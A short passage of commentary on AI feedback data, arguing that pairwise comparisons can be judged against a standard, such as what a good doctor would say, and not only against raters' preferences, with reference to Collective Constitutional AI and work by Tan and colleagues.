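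This is a good argument for collecting comparisons, but it doesn't show that preferences are the right target. A larger and more varied group of people can still give hasty answers. The two sides may be closer than they appear, however, because comparisons can be based on a standard rather than a preference. Developers can ask which answer a good doctor would give, or which is more respectful, as Collective Constitutional AI asked its AI judge. They could adopt much of what Tan and colleagues want while keeping their current data format and software, if they could settle who writes the standards.
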